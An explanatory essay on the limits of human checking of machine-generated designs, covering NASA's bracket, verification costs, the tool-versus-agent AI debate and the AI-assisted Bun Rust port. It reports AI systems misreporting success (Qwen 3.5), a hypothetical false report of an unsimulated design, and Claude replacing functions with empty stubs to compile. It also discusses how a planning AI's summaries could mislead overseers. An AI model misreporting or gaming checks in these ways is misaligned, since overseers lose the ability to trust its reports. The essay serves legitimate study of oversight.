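# The limits of human checking of machine-generated designs: information volume, verification cost and reliance on summaries

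## What does a person have to check when a machine produces the design?

Human checking of machine-generated designs is the work people do to decide whether to use something a computer has designed, such as a machine part, a program, a molecule, a mathematical proof or a plan. For decades computers mostly drew and calculated what an engineer had already thought of, but software now also proposes designs. It can generate and reject proposals far faster than anyone can read them, and it usually delivers one finished result with a short account of how it got there. The limits of human checking depend on how much people can learn from these, and how much time and money that takes. Writers on AI risk argued about this in 2011 and 2012, when the machines they discussed were mostly hypothetical, and engineers and programmers now face the problem at work.

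A bracket is a useful first example because it is small and has a clear purpose. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) describes how engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used commercial software to design one for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope for studying planets around other stars. The bracket had to hold a mirror assembly on the back of the telescope.

### From request to approval

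The request was for a light bracket that would hold a 1.35 kg assembly. The engineers turned it into six requirements:

- bolt holes that fit the mirror assembly
- bolt holes that fit the back of the telescope
- no metal in the way of the assembly or its light paths
- survival of the shock when the parachute opens, at 10 g vertically and 3 g sideways
- a lowest natural frequency above 100 Hz, so that the telescope's cooler does not set the bracket ringing
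- a target mass of 0.2 kg

A list like this is a *specification*, a written statement of what a design must and must not do. The vertical shock is about 132 newtons, a little less than the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. One engineer spent about half an hour encoding the requirements by marking the metal that had to stay around the bolts and the regions that had to stay empty, then entering the loads and the manufacturing method.

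The software then ran a *search*, in which a machine generates, scores and discards *candidate designs*, each a complete proposal, in this case for a bracket. The search relied heavily on topology optimisation, which calculates the stress throughout a block of material, removes the material that carries little of it, and repeats the calculation on what remains. The search took about an hour. Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware* quotes McClelland's estimate that such software completes roughly one iteration a minute, while human designers complete one every week or two.

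Scoring commonly has two stages. *EngiWorld* (2026) is a set of engineering tasks for testing AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long jobs with software tools. It first checks that an optimised design satisfies every constraint, and only then gives the design a quality score between 0 and 1. For the bracket, the constraints would be the bolt holes, clearances, loads and frequency, and the score would measure stiffness at 0.2 kg. A bracket with one hole in the wrong place would get no score, however stiff it was.

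Most candidate designs are discarded. A *rejection reason* is the stated or recorded ground for discarding one, and some systems now write theirs out. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra redesign a stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a blood vessel open. The model's task was to reduce the strain in the bends of the stent's zigzag struts. In the first round it submitted three candidates with its reasons and predictions. Much longer struts lowered the strain by 15%, but the opened stent did not meet the width requirement. Wider tips on the bends, with shorter struts, increased the strain. New edge shapes on every bend lowered it by 24%, and the later rounds refined that idea.

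The machine finishes by writing a *work report*, a summary of what it did, found and discarded. A person can compare this report with the *execution record*, the full log of the machine's actions and results. For the stent sessions, Starostina and colleagues kept every message, tool call, result and cost.

Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, had a team of AI agents analyse a steel L-bracket from a photograph, which took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar. Reviewing agents could pass a piece of work, pass it with a warning, or reject it and send it back. The supervising engineer had to resolve every warning before signing. Wilke regards that signature as irreplaceable, partly because a bracket's true dimensions cannot be determined from a single photograph and someone has to measure it.

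Each of these reviews is a *check*, meaning any procedure, human or automatic, that accepts or rejects a design. The *verification cost* is the time, money and skill needed to establish that a design meets its specification. It can be large compared with the time, money and skill the search takes. NASA's *Evolved Structures* (2023) allows an hour for the search and between a day and three weeks to make the part, and nobody can physically test a bracket until it is made.

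### False accepts and false rejects

A check can err by passing a flawed design (a *false accept*) or failing a sound one (a *false reject*).

NASA engineers ran vibration tests on three finished brackets, and the lowest natural frequency of each was within 3% of the simulated value, which McClelland counts as good agreement. An error of that size can still let a flawed design pass. If a bracket has a simulated frequency of 102 Hz and the true value is 3% lower, its true frequency is about 99 Hz, below the 100 Hz limit. Engineers can guard against this by requiring a simulated frequency of at least 103.1 Hz (100 divided by 0.97), but they would then reject a bracket simulated at 102 Hz even if its true frequency were 104 Hz. Raising the threshold lets fewer flawed designs pass but rejects more sound ones, and reducing both errors requires a more accurate check.

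The same simulations greatly underestimated the brackets' strength. The brackets generally failed at loads more than 200% above the predicted ones, which McClelland thinks is probably because the software based each prediction on the stress at the bracket's single worst point. The error is on the safe side, but a search that relies on the strength check may reject lighter brackets that would have held.

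A design can fail an automated check for reasons unrelated to physics. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, asked AI agents to design parts to written briefs and checked the results automatically. In the longest run, nine of 50 designs passed every requirement. Two of those nine had already met their displacement and buckling limits by wide margins, and had failed earlier only because the checker could not find their mass in the submitted files. The repair consisted largely of adding the missing entries. NASA tells its engineers to stop at any discrepancy and find out whether the product or the verification procedure caused it.

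### Four questions about one bracket

Suppose the mirror bracket arrives with a work report that recommends it, and an engineer must approve it or send it back. She can ask:

- Does the design meet the specification?
- Does the specification describe what people wanted?
- Did the search discard a better or safer candidate?
- Is the work report true?

Systems engineers have long separated the two questions that concern the specification. NASA uses "verification" for evidence that a product meets every written requirement, and "validation" for evidence that it does what its users expect where they will use it. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) add that one can validate the requirements themselves by asking whether they represent the customer's need. Discarded candidates and work reports get less attention in this tradition, presumably because the designer was a colleague who could explain what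 she had tried.

All four questions are separate, in the sense that the answer to any one can be bad while the other three are good.

A simulation can show that a bracket meets its specification when it does not. To calculate stress, software divides a part into a mesh of small elements, and a coarse mesh can understate the peak stress at a sharp corner. The simulated stress can then fall below the limit while the real stress exceeds it. This can happen even if the requirements are right and the discarded candidates were all worse. The report may also be accurate if it gives only the simulated stress, but it would be false if it declared the bracket safe. Starostina and colleagues found an error of this kind in a plate with a hole, which they had optimised with Tosca, an industrial program for shaping parts. The peak stress was 95.5 megapascals on Tosca's own mesh and 109.4 on a finer one,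 because the program had built a sharp step that its coarse mesh could not resolve.

A mistake in the specification is harder to see from the design files. NASA also gave the mirror bracket to two expert human engineers, whose fourth version met all six requirements but couldn't readily be milled or 3D printed, because none of the requirements mentioned manufacture. Software given the same requirements could have produced a bracket that was just as hard to make, even if its report was accurate and it had rejected no better design. The engineers avoided this by adding manufacturing constraints to the software's input.

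The wording of a requirement can also lead to a poor design. In early trials, when the prompt identified the part as a stent, GPT-6 Astra lengthened it in two of three answers. This reduced the part's shortening as a percentage of its length but did not improve the design, so Starostina and colleagues set the limit on shortening in millimetres. The problem is clearest with Wilke's L-bracket, because the agents had to infer the material and the loading largely from a picture, and even a good calculation might be for a load that the bracket never carries.

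NASA's load tests provide a real example of how a better candidate can be lost. Simulations predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the machined one, but the machined one tested significantly stronger. McClelland suspects that the data for the printing alloys were less accurate. Anyone who had kept only the bracket with the highest predicted strength would have discarded the strongest one. This could have happened even if the specification was sound, the scores were reported truthfully and the printed bracket met every requirement.

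Which design is "better" may also depend on a choice that nobody made openly. *SimJEB* (2021), a collection of simulated jet engine brackets, illustrates that lower mass almost always trades off against stiffness and strength. Every category contained at least one design that was best under some weighting of mass against displacement. A search that returns a single bracket applies only one weighting, so an engineer who would have accepted another 20 grams for more margin never learns that she had the option.

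Finally, the report can be false even when the bracket is good. Suppose the machine simulates version 18, thickens a rib, and submits the result as version 19, reporting that version 19 passed at 10 g. Version 19 happens to be sound, it is what everyone wanted, and the search discarded nothing better. But the engineer who relied on the report was lucky, because version 19 was never simulated. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) discusses nearly the same case, in which design G18 becomes G19 while the simulation is still running, and maintains that the results for G18 cannot automatically count as evidence for G19. *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents* (2026) describes software that tracks whether evidence is still fresh after an edit.

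False reports occur in practice. Starostina and colleagues asked weaker language models to set up their own simulations of a bar under tension. One of them, Qwen 3.5, reported success in three of nine sessions after accepting a set-up that measured the wrong thing. In one of those three sessions, the pulling force was zero.

The four questions require different evidence. To check whether a bracket meets its specification, an engineer needs only the bracket and the specification. To find out whether the specification is right, she has to talk to the telescope's builders or try the bracket in realistic use. To check the discarded candidates and whether the report is true, she has to read the execution record, which is by far the longest of the documents.

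### Inspection, testing and proof

Inspection means looking at an object or at its drawings and records. NASA gives the example of a safety pin that must carry a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight". An inspector can check for the flag at a glance, and can also count the bolt holes in a bracket. Looking works badly for properties without a visible sign. The designs that Son and colleagues collected include a spacecraft panel that failed because it had more than ten times the permitted mass per unit of area. The corrected version had nearly the same outward shape.

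Testing means using the thing and measuring what happens. It can expose faults that nobody thought to look for, but it yields data only under the conditions tried. A bracket that holds 132 newtons once may crack after ten thousand repetitions. Tests of parts can also miss a failure of the whole. In one case in *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), where AI agents had to design working mechanisms, a simulation ran properly and returned 21 valid samples, but the tool bit that the mechanism was meant to drive hardly moved. NASA classes simulation as analysis rather than testing because no physical part is involved, but simulation also covers only the load cases that somebody chose to run.

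Proof covers every case within its assumptions. Imagine that the bracket were a plain aluminium strip, fixed at one end, with a length L of 50 mm, a width b of 20 mm and a thickness t of 5 mm. For a force F at the free end, elementary beam theory gives the largest bending stress as

σ = 6FL / (bt²)

At 132 newtons the stress is about 79 megapascals, and a common aircraft-grade aluminium begins to deform permanently at around 276 megapascals. Solving the formula for F shows that the strip stays below that limit for every force under 460 newtons, so nobody has to try the forces one by one. However, a real strip may have a flaw in the metal or a loose bolt, which the formula doesn't account for.

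The length, width and thickness, together with the formula, would make a simple *certificate*, which is extra evidence supplied with a design so that a simple procedure can confirm a stated property. A reader could confirm the strip's strength with a pocket calculator, without repeating the search that produced the design. The branching shapes produced by topology optimisation have no such simple formula, so engineers prove weaker properties of them. Wilke's system, for instance, requires every simulated result to fall between upper and lower bounds derived by analysis. This check can reveal a mistake somewhere, but a result that passes may still be wrong.

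### Other kinds of output

The same questions apply beyond metal parts, though the available checks vary. Machine-written code often arrives as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a program, submitted for review before it is merged. Reviewers can read the code, run it, and check some properties with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker together raised the success rate of machine-written factory-control code from 47% to 72%, so more than a quarter of the attempts still failed.

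A program can confirm each step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, but a person must still check that the theorem is the intended one. Calculation can narrow the candidates for a new material or molecule, but someone eventually has to make the substance and measure it. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of what AI agents produce, lists execution, fabrication, simulation and deployment as ways to check engineering designs. Many plans can be checked only by simulation or deployment, and deploying a plan means carrying it out to see whether it works.

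## Why did some think it safe to let a machine propose and people choose, and what was the objection?

The software that designed NASA's mirror bracket produced only a shape and some predictions. It could not make the bracket, and nothing more happened until an engineer approved its output. In 2011 and 2012 several writers on AI risk argued about whether this arrangement would still be safe with a machine far more intelligent than its users. Supporters called a machine that only proposes a "tool AI", as opposed to an "agent", which acts on its own conclusions.

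The argument began when people kept asking Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, to evaluate the Singularity Institute. The institute's researchers expected someone to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. They thought it would reshape the world to suit its goal, and they wanted to work out beforehand how to give it a goal compatible with human values. Karnofsky suggested building a machine that would only give advice.

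### The proposal

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, debated the idea by phone and then over six weeks of email. Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who supported the institute. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. A driver enters a destination and gets a route and a map. The driver can rule out a road and ask again, but the software doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky pictured an AGI that would do the same for much larger goals, and his example was becoming powerful.

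He then wrote the idea out as pseudocode, an outline of a program that no computer could run as it stands. Applied to the bracket, it would work like this:

1. `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a scoring rule. For the bracket, the rule would reward stiffness and low mass.
2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop that takes every possible action in turn, in this case every possible bracket.
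3. `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data)` predicts what would happen if someone took the action. The data are fixed in advance, and there are more of them than any person could process.
4. `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome)` scores the predicted outcome.
5. `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` compares that score with the best so far. If the new score is higher, the program stores it and its action in place of the old ones.
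6. `report($leading_action)` runs once the loop has finished. It breaks the winning action into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

If three brackets score 40, 70 and 55, the program stores the first, replaces it with the second, discards the third and reports the second. It keeps no record of the other two, so a user who wanted to know why the third was rejected would have to run the comparison again.

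Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers. Tallinn said this was also the function that worried him, and called it "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. A powerful predictor might take over extra computing resources to answer a very hard question. He added that someone could attach a short "master" program that kept asking for the best next step and carrying it out. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, and that the machine would be dangerous in greedy or malicious hands. But he didn't see why prediction itself should be risky, since people work out the consequences of actions all the time without performing them. The two men said much less about the last line, `report`, which other critics attacked a year later.

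Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, reduced the proposal to two steps. First, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. Then the agent executes the action, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions. Because the second step contains no instruction to maximise anything, he saw no reason to expect trickery in it. A tool might misinterpret the question and rank the wrong option first, but the user could look at its reasoning, change a parameter and try again.

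He thought it was very important for people to be able to try again, because complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that a tool would let people experiment before anyone acted. He put the probability of disaster above 90% if people instead released an agent with a carefully designed goal, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety.

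### Asking a chess computer why

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, started with the loop over all possible actions, because Google Maps doesn't check all possible routes. A standard method called A* search takes each partial route, adds the distance already covered, g, to an estimate of the distance remaining, h, and extends the partial route with the lowest total. A common way to speed this up is to give the estimate extra weight and rank partial routes by

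g + w × h, where w is greater than 1

If h never overestimates, the program returns a route at most w times as long as the shortest one. With w set at 1.5 and a shortest route of 100 km, it could return one of 150 km. The details of the algorithm, rather than the driver's request, determine which route within that limit she gets.

Yudkowsky expected the same of any machine that plans in the real world. Its answer would depend on both the goal and which options its search happened to generate easily. This also limits what a report can include about alternatives, because the search never examined most of them and so produced no reasons for rejecting them.

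He then gave two examples of machine recommendations that people could not check. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, and the player asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible lines of play, too large for anyone to read. Each line ends in a position that the program has scored with a formula, and the recommendation depends on how all those scores combine. In his other example, a machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, and people cannot confirm for themselves even that the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

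However, people can sometimes check an answer without following the reasons for it. A laboratory could make the protein and measure its shape, just as NASA's engineers shook their finished brackets without retracing the search. The objection is strongest when a trial is too expensive or can't be undone. A player can test the pawn move only by playing it, and a plan to reorganise a country's food supply is hard to test on a smaller scale.

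### Requiring plans that people can understand

Yudkowsky thought that the obvious remedy, making the machine prefer plans it can explain, would cause new failures, because the machine would then also optimise the explanation's effect on its reader. He borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that he will soon die of it whatever he does, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient understands the answer perfectly, and believing it leads him to take his own life, as the machine predicted. His death makes the forecast come true and removes the disease at no cost.

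Other scoring rules fail in different ways. If the machine scores only how good the result is for the patient, it may tell him something false that leads him to do the right thing. If it scores how happy he is, it can raise the score by persuading him to take drugs.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that no one needed to score the explanation. A fixed procedure could print the plan in readable form, and another could answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" Programmers would study the output, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then carry out the plan by other means.

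Yudkowsky didn't think a fixed procedure could do this. Every action has an enormous number of consequences, and a reader who asks about effects means the ones she cares about. He imagined two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A machine with no information that people value music may not list the loss. If it lists every effect instead, the reader will "be there forever". So even a plain printout needs a rule for what to leave out, and writing a good one takes a fair amount of knowledge about what people value.

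Karnofsky replied that software developers had solved this problem many times. He couldn't have made sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but he could get what he needed from the route map. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar competition to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and any recommendation it made would have been hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good tools for understanding it. Neither had looked into it, and the exchange ended there.

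Google Maps is an easy case for Karnofsky's side. People already know what can be wrong with a route, such as its length, tolls or a closed road, so a designer knows what to put on the map. Nobody has a similar list of what can be wrong with a plan to cure all diseases. Yudkowsky did not think it was hopeless to make machines readable, though. He intended to keep parts of his own AI designs understandable to programmers, and expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty.

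### When the summary takes over from the goal

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) treated the summary as central to the problem. He imagined asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. In the hopeful version, the tool offers two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases, and people choose the second.

He expected a much longer list. It might begin with killing everyone by plague, nuclear weapons and tiny robots, go on to dozens of ways of lobotomising everyone, and perhaps never reach a plan anyone would accept. He granted that such a list would still be useful, because the machine's operators would see that it had misunderstood the request and could correct it and run it again.

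But the operators have to recognise the bad plans. An efficient plan that killed everyone would consist of small steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, running a certain algorithm and emailing a certain politician, or it might be a long series of typed commands. Each step could look harmless, and people would have to rely on the machine's summary to learn where the steps led.

The machine therefore needs a criterion for a good summary. Suppose its programmers choose "people in the future would agree that the summary was good". A plan that kills everyone, summarised as a cure for everyone, might score well, depending on how the programmers defined agreement for a case where nobody is left to disagree. A plan that alters people's brains until they approve of the summary might also score well. If the programmers try to define a good summary objectively and forget something, such as people's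 freedom to run their own lives, the search can select a plan that sacrifices it without the summary mentioning the loss. Armstrong concluded that the summary criterion plays the role that a goal plays in an agent, and that a mistake in it could be just as harmful.

People also can't fix the criterion by picking the best of several summaries. A reader has to understand the plan to judge whether a summary is faithful, and she is relying on the summary because she can't. A summary of the differences between the summaries would have the same problem. An engineer can avoid this problem with a bracket by measuring it, but nobody can measure a plan that hasn't been carried out.

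What remains is to train the machine on small problems whose answers people know, and to spot-check some summaries against the plans they describe. Armstrong thought this was better than letting the machine act freely but not much of a safeguard. Good summaries of small plans don't guarantee a good summary of a plan that would change the whole future of humanity. (How much a sample can show is partly a statistical question.)

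### Does a tool have a reason to mislead?

Armstrong also thought a tool's plans would be seductive. If a plan began with killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, people would become suspicious after the second murder and stop. An abandoned plan doesn't achieve its goal, so the machine would favour plans that people would not want to abandon until it was too late.

Commenters on Armstrong's post objected that a tool, as Karnofsky defined it, only reports which plans would score highly and has no goal of getting them adopted. Whether this answers Armstrong depends on how the program calculates the score. Suppose v is the value of a plan if people carry it out, and q is the probability that they accept it after reading the report. A program could rank plans by v alone or by q × v, the plan's expected value once people have read the report.

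Suppose plan A is worth 100, but only 10% of people would accept it if it were described honestly. Plan B is worth 60, and 90% would accept it. The first program ranks plans by worth alone, so it ranks A first, and a false description would not change that. The second multiplies worth by acceptance, so it scores A at 10 and B at 54. But if a misleading description raised acceptance of A to 80%, A would score 80 and rank first, so the second program could achieve a higher score by misleading people.

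Karnofsky's pseudocode is closest to the first program, because it predicts the outcome of an action without modelling the effect of the report. If a tool works this way, his claim that it has no motive to deceive is sound. Part of Armstrong's argument still applies. An accurate forecast of a ten-year plan has to allow for people giving up in year two, so the first program will still favour plans that people stick with, though it has no reason to describe them falsely. One commenter noted that this may help, since people would refuse to carry out a plan such as "kill everyone".

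A report can also mislead without any intent to deceive, as when the Tosca program understated the stress in a plate because its mesh was coarse.

Another reply was that people could inspect a tool's workings instead of trusting its summary. One commenter pointed to spam filters, which sort email far faster than people can, by a method engineers understand well. A second commenter answered that most methods more powerful than a basic spam filter are harder to understand. An engineer may know exactly how such a program separates spam from other mail and still be unable to say why it misclassified a particular message.

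A third suggestion was a chain in which people monitor a weaker AI and the weaker AI monitors a stronger one. Each monitor has to understand the system above it well enough to notice a problem, and to report the problem in terms the monitor below it can follow. The last report still has to be a summary that a person can read.

Karnofsky's position therefore holds only if programmers can separate calculating from acting, the score ignores the effect of the report, a fixed display shows whatever would change the user's mind, and people keep making the choices. Karnofsky expected people to keep choosing because he thought nearly all software makes suggestions, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a car applies stability control without asking the driver and that trading programs place orders within microseconds.

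To show that a tool will deceive people, the critics have to assume that the search optimises the report for its effect on readers. They can show that it may leave out something important by assuming only that the plan is too long or too obscure to read in full and that the rule for shortening it is imperfect. This second claim doesn't depend on superintelligence, and it could hold even for the design of a simple part such as a bracket.

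### Showing people the outcome first

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a variation in which the machine acts, but only after describing the likely results of a command and waiting for confirmation. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a set of notes for a reading group on the book, Katja Grace doubted that such a preview would help much. The machine would have to leave out nearly everything about the future to fit its description into a short conversation. If it basically understands people's values, the feature that would ruin the outcome is probably subtle, and people will notice it only if the machine points it out. Grace concluded that a preview helps in a middle range of cases, where the machine suspects that something might bother people but isn't sure. If it is wrong about their values and doesn't know how, it won't know what to point out.

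The same condition applies to a machine that asks questions as it works. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an online reference article, says that an AI with limited tasks has a safety advantage because it can consult its user before and during the job, provided it recognises when something is ambiguous. The written requirements for the mirror bracket left out how NASA intended to make it. A machine designing the bracket could have asked, but only if it had some reason to think this mattered.

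## How long would it take to read every candidate and every reason for rejection?

Yudkowsky said that someone who had to read every effect of a plan would "be there forever". The real figure for a search depends on how many candidates it discards, how much it writes about each and how fast people read:

T = N × w / r

Here T is the reading time in minutes, N is the number of candidates, w is the number of words about each one, and r is the reading speed in words per minute.

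Suppose a search discards a million candidates and gives a reason of 100 words for each. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Reading the reasons would take

1,000,000 × 100 / 238 ≈ 420,000 minutes ≈ 7,000 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is three and a half years for one person.

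Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, so reading everything would take about 5,600 to 9,500 hours. Brysbaert found that the normal speed often given in textbooks, 300 words a minute, came partly from short, easy test passages and from a much-copied table based on ten students, apparently all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone who wanted to remember the reasons would need about 12,000 hours, at the 138 words a minute that the reading researcher Ronald Carver gave for memorising a text.

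If the reader also spends 30 seconds deciding whether each reason is a good one, she needs another 8,300 hours.

A small search is much easier to read in full. NASA's bracket software ran for about an hour at roughly one iteration a minute, so it went through about 60 designs. If it had written 100 words about each, an engineer could have read them all in 25 minutes. A large organisation could manage even the 7,000 hours of reading. Four people could do it in a year, and at $50 an hour it would cost $350,000, which might be worth paying for a new drug or aircraft. The problem is that the number of candidates can grow very quickly.

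### Combinations and comparisons

Twenty yes-or-no choices, such as whether to put a rib in a certain place, can produce 1,048,576 (2²⁰) designs. Each further choice doubles the total, so 30 choices can produce about 1.07 billion. Reading 100 words about each design would take 7.5 million hours, or more than 3,700 working years.

Comparing designs with each other adds more reading, because n candidates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A person could read one 100-word reason for each of 1,000 candidates in seven hours. Those candidates form 499,500 pairs, and reading 100 words about each pair would take 3,500 hours.

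People don't usually need to compare every pair of candidates. Karnofsky's loop compares each new candidate only with the best one so far, so a million candidates require fewer than a million comparisons. This works when a single score captures everything the user wants. If she is still deciding how much extra mass to accept for extra stiffness, the best candidate depends on that decision, and she may want to compare many of the rejected candidates with one another.

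### How fast people can inspect code

The chosen design may also be very long, and people read more slowly when they are looking for mistakes. The best measurements come from programming.

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes IBM's method of inspecting code. A team of four, typically a moderator, designer, coder and tester, first studied the code separately at about 125 lines an hour, then went through it together at about 150 lines an hour. Fagan advised teams to meet for at most two hours at a time and at most twice a day, because tired teams found fewer errors.

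Those rates are for systems software, such as parts of an operating system. A team at the insurer Aetna inspected an ordinary business program at 539 lines an hour, but that figure comes from a single program of 4,439 statements. IBM was reporting on its own method, and Fagan warned that the results did not represent every situation. He offered the systems rates as cautious figures for a first schedule.

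Thirty years later, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to the company's teleconferencing software for ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives the totals as 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. Jason Cohen, whose company Smart Bear supplied the reviewing software and analysed the data, told Dr. Dobb's that the developers held no meetings and used no print-outs. The study's recommended limits were 400 to 500 lines an hour and 400 lines at a time. Its conclusion was that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

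Smart Bear had a product to sell, and the article leaves out the statistical methods. The company judged reviews by the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, although nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Some fast reviews may have found little because the code was simple. The developers seem to have ignored the size limit, since the 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each.

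### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner replaced more than half a million lines of code in Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript, in much less time than anyone would need to read them. Most of Bun was written in the programming language Zig, and its users kept running into crashes and memory leaks. Sumner wanted to move the Zig code to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this with about 64 copies of Anthropic's language model Claude running at once. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he was writing about his employer's product.

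The Zig code came to 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The table applies the inspection rates to a program of that length.

| Rate | Lines an hour | Hours for 535,496 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan, team meetings on systems software | 150 | 3,570 |
| Fagan, team meetings on Aetna's business program | 539 | 993 |
| AgileConnection, lower end of the recommended limit | 400 | 1,339 |
| AgileConnection, reviewer probably not looking | 1,000 | 535 |

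Bun is more like an operating system than an insurer's business program, so Fagan's slower rate is the better guide. At that rate, his four-person team would need about 890 working days if it met for four hours a day. If each member also prepared at 125 lines an hour, meetings and preparation together would take about 31,000 person-hours.

The port took 11 days, or 264 hours. To keep up, someone who never slept would have had to read more than 2,000 lines an hour, twice the speed at which the Cisco study assumed that people had stopped looking. These figures are also low, because the change that Sumner finally merged added 1,009,272 lines, and a reader checking a translation has to look at the original too. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so reading one minute's output at 400 lines an hour would take more than three hours.

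Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system, they made 1,386,826 comparisons between expected and actual results. He merged the port only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he confirmed that the tests were running.

Two further copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when he saw a recurring fault. At one point Claude got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to excuse its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behavior stopped within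 hours. He also read "a lot of the code" himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side.

The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), and Sumner's team has fixed them all. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the code's release on August 20, three months after the merge. Between the merge and the release, the team ran further security reviews and automatic tests.

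Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, asked in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) how tests that had let so many bugs through in the Zig version could be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed slop". Part of the answer is that a port only has to behave as the old program did, bugs included, and the tests can compare the two. But the tests can't detect a change in behaviour that none of them covers, and the 19 regressions show that there were such changes.

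### What the record contains about rejected options

Options can drop out of a search because they lost on score, because a rule excluded them, or because the search never generated them.

A candidate rejected for its score leaves the fullest record, because the search generated it, tested it and found something better, as GPT-6 Astra did with the wider tips for its stent. A reader can look at the test result and ask whether the scoring was right. She can also start with the near misses, and reading 100 words about each of the top 100 would take 42 minutes. This shortcut is sensible if the scores are accurate, but the predicted strengths in NASA's load tests were not. The bracket that proved strongest had been predicted to be weaker than its printed rivals.

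A rule can exclude a huge number of designs at once. If a designer with 20 yes-or-no choices rules out ribs in one place, she removes 524,288 designs with one sentence. Sumner rejected C++, another programming language, because avoiding memory errors would still depend on programmers following a style guide. That reason rules out every possible C++ version of Bun, although he didn't write any of them. Such a reason is quick to read, but it deserves more care than a single design's score because, if it is wrong, all the designs it excludes are lost.

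A program records a reason for rejecting a candidate when it tests the candidate or applies a rule to it, so an option that the search never generated has no recorded reason. Sumner's post, for example, doesn't discuss Swift, a language that also frees most memory automatically. A reader can't tell whether he considered Swift and dismissed it or never thought of it. A complete log of the options he considered would settle that, but it wouldn't show whether Swift would have been better.

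Kelley thought the post offered a choice between a style guide and a safer language, and left out the more important point that the main way to remove bugs is to spend engineers' time on removing them. Sumner did mention continuing to fix bugs one at a time, but rejected it because new ones would keep appearing. Kelley seems to have meant a more serious effort. Someone with experience of other Zig projects had to raise the point, because nothing in a list of considered options would prompt a reader to think of it.

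The designs a search never tries can far outnumber those in its log. If it tries a million of the 1.07 billion designs that 30 choices allow, someone who spends 7,000 hours reading the whole log will have covered about 0.1% of the possible designs.

A proof can sometimes cover options that nobody generated. The weighted A* search that Yudkowsky described guarantees that no route on the map beats the chosen one by more than a known factor, without listing the others. Such a guarantee can replace a very long list of reasons for rejection. It applies only to routes on the map, so if the map contains only roads, the driver will not learn that a train would have been faster.

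### How much grouping can save

Going through every reason separately would take the reader 7,000 hours and would often be foolish. If the million rejections shared only 200 distinct reasons, she could read each reason once in 84 minutes. If she also read ten cases under each reason to check whether it applied, she would finish in about 15 hours.

Grouping near-duplicates also reduces the reading time. A search might test a hundred rib thicknesses between 4 and 5 mm and reject every one below 4.6 mm because the rib vibrates at too low a frequency. One sentence can explain all of those rejections if a thinner rib always lowers the frequency. That needs checking, because a thinner rib is also lighter, and less mass tends to raise the frequency.

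Sumner's port relied heavily on grouping. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for translating all 1,448 files. He could read the guide and the list of rules for handling memory far more quickly than he could work out the same decisions from the code. Later the software sorted about 16,000 compiler errors by the part of the program they came from, and different copies of Claude worked through them in parallel.

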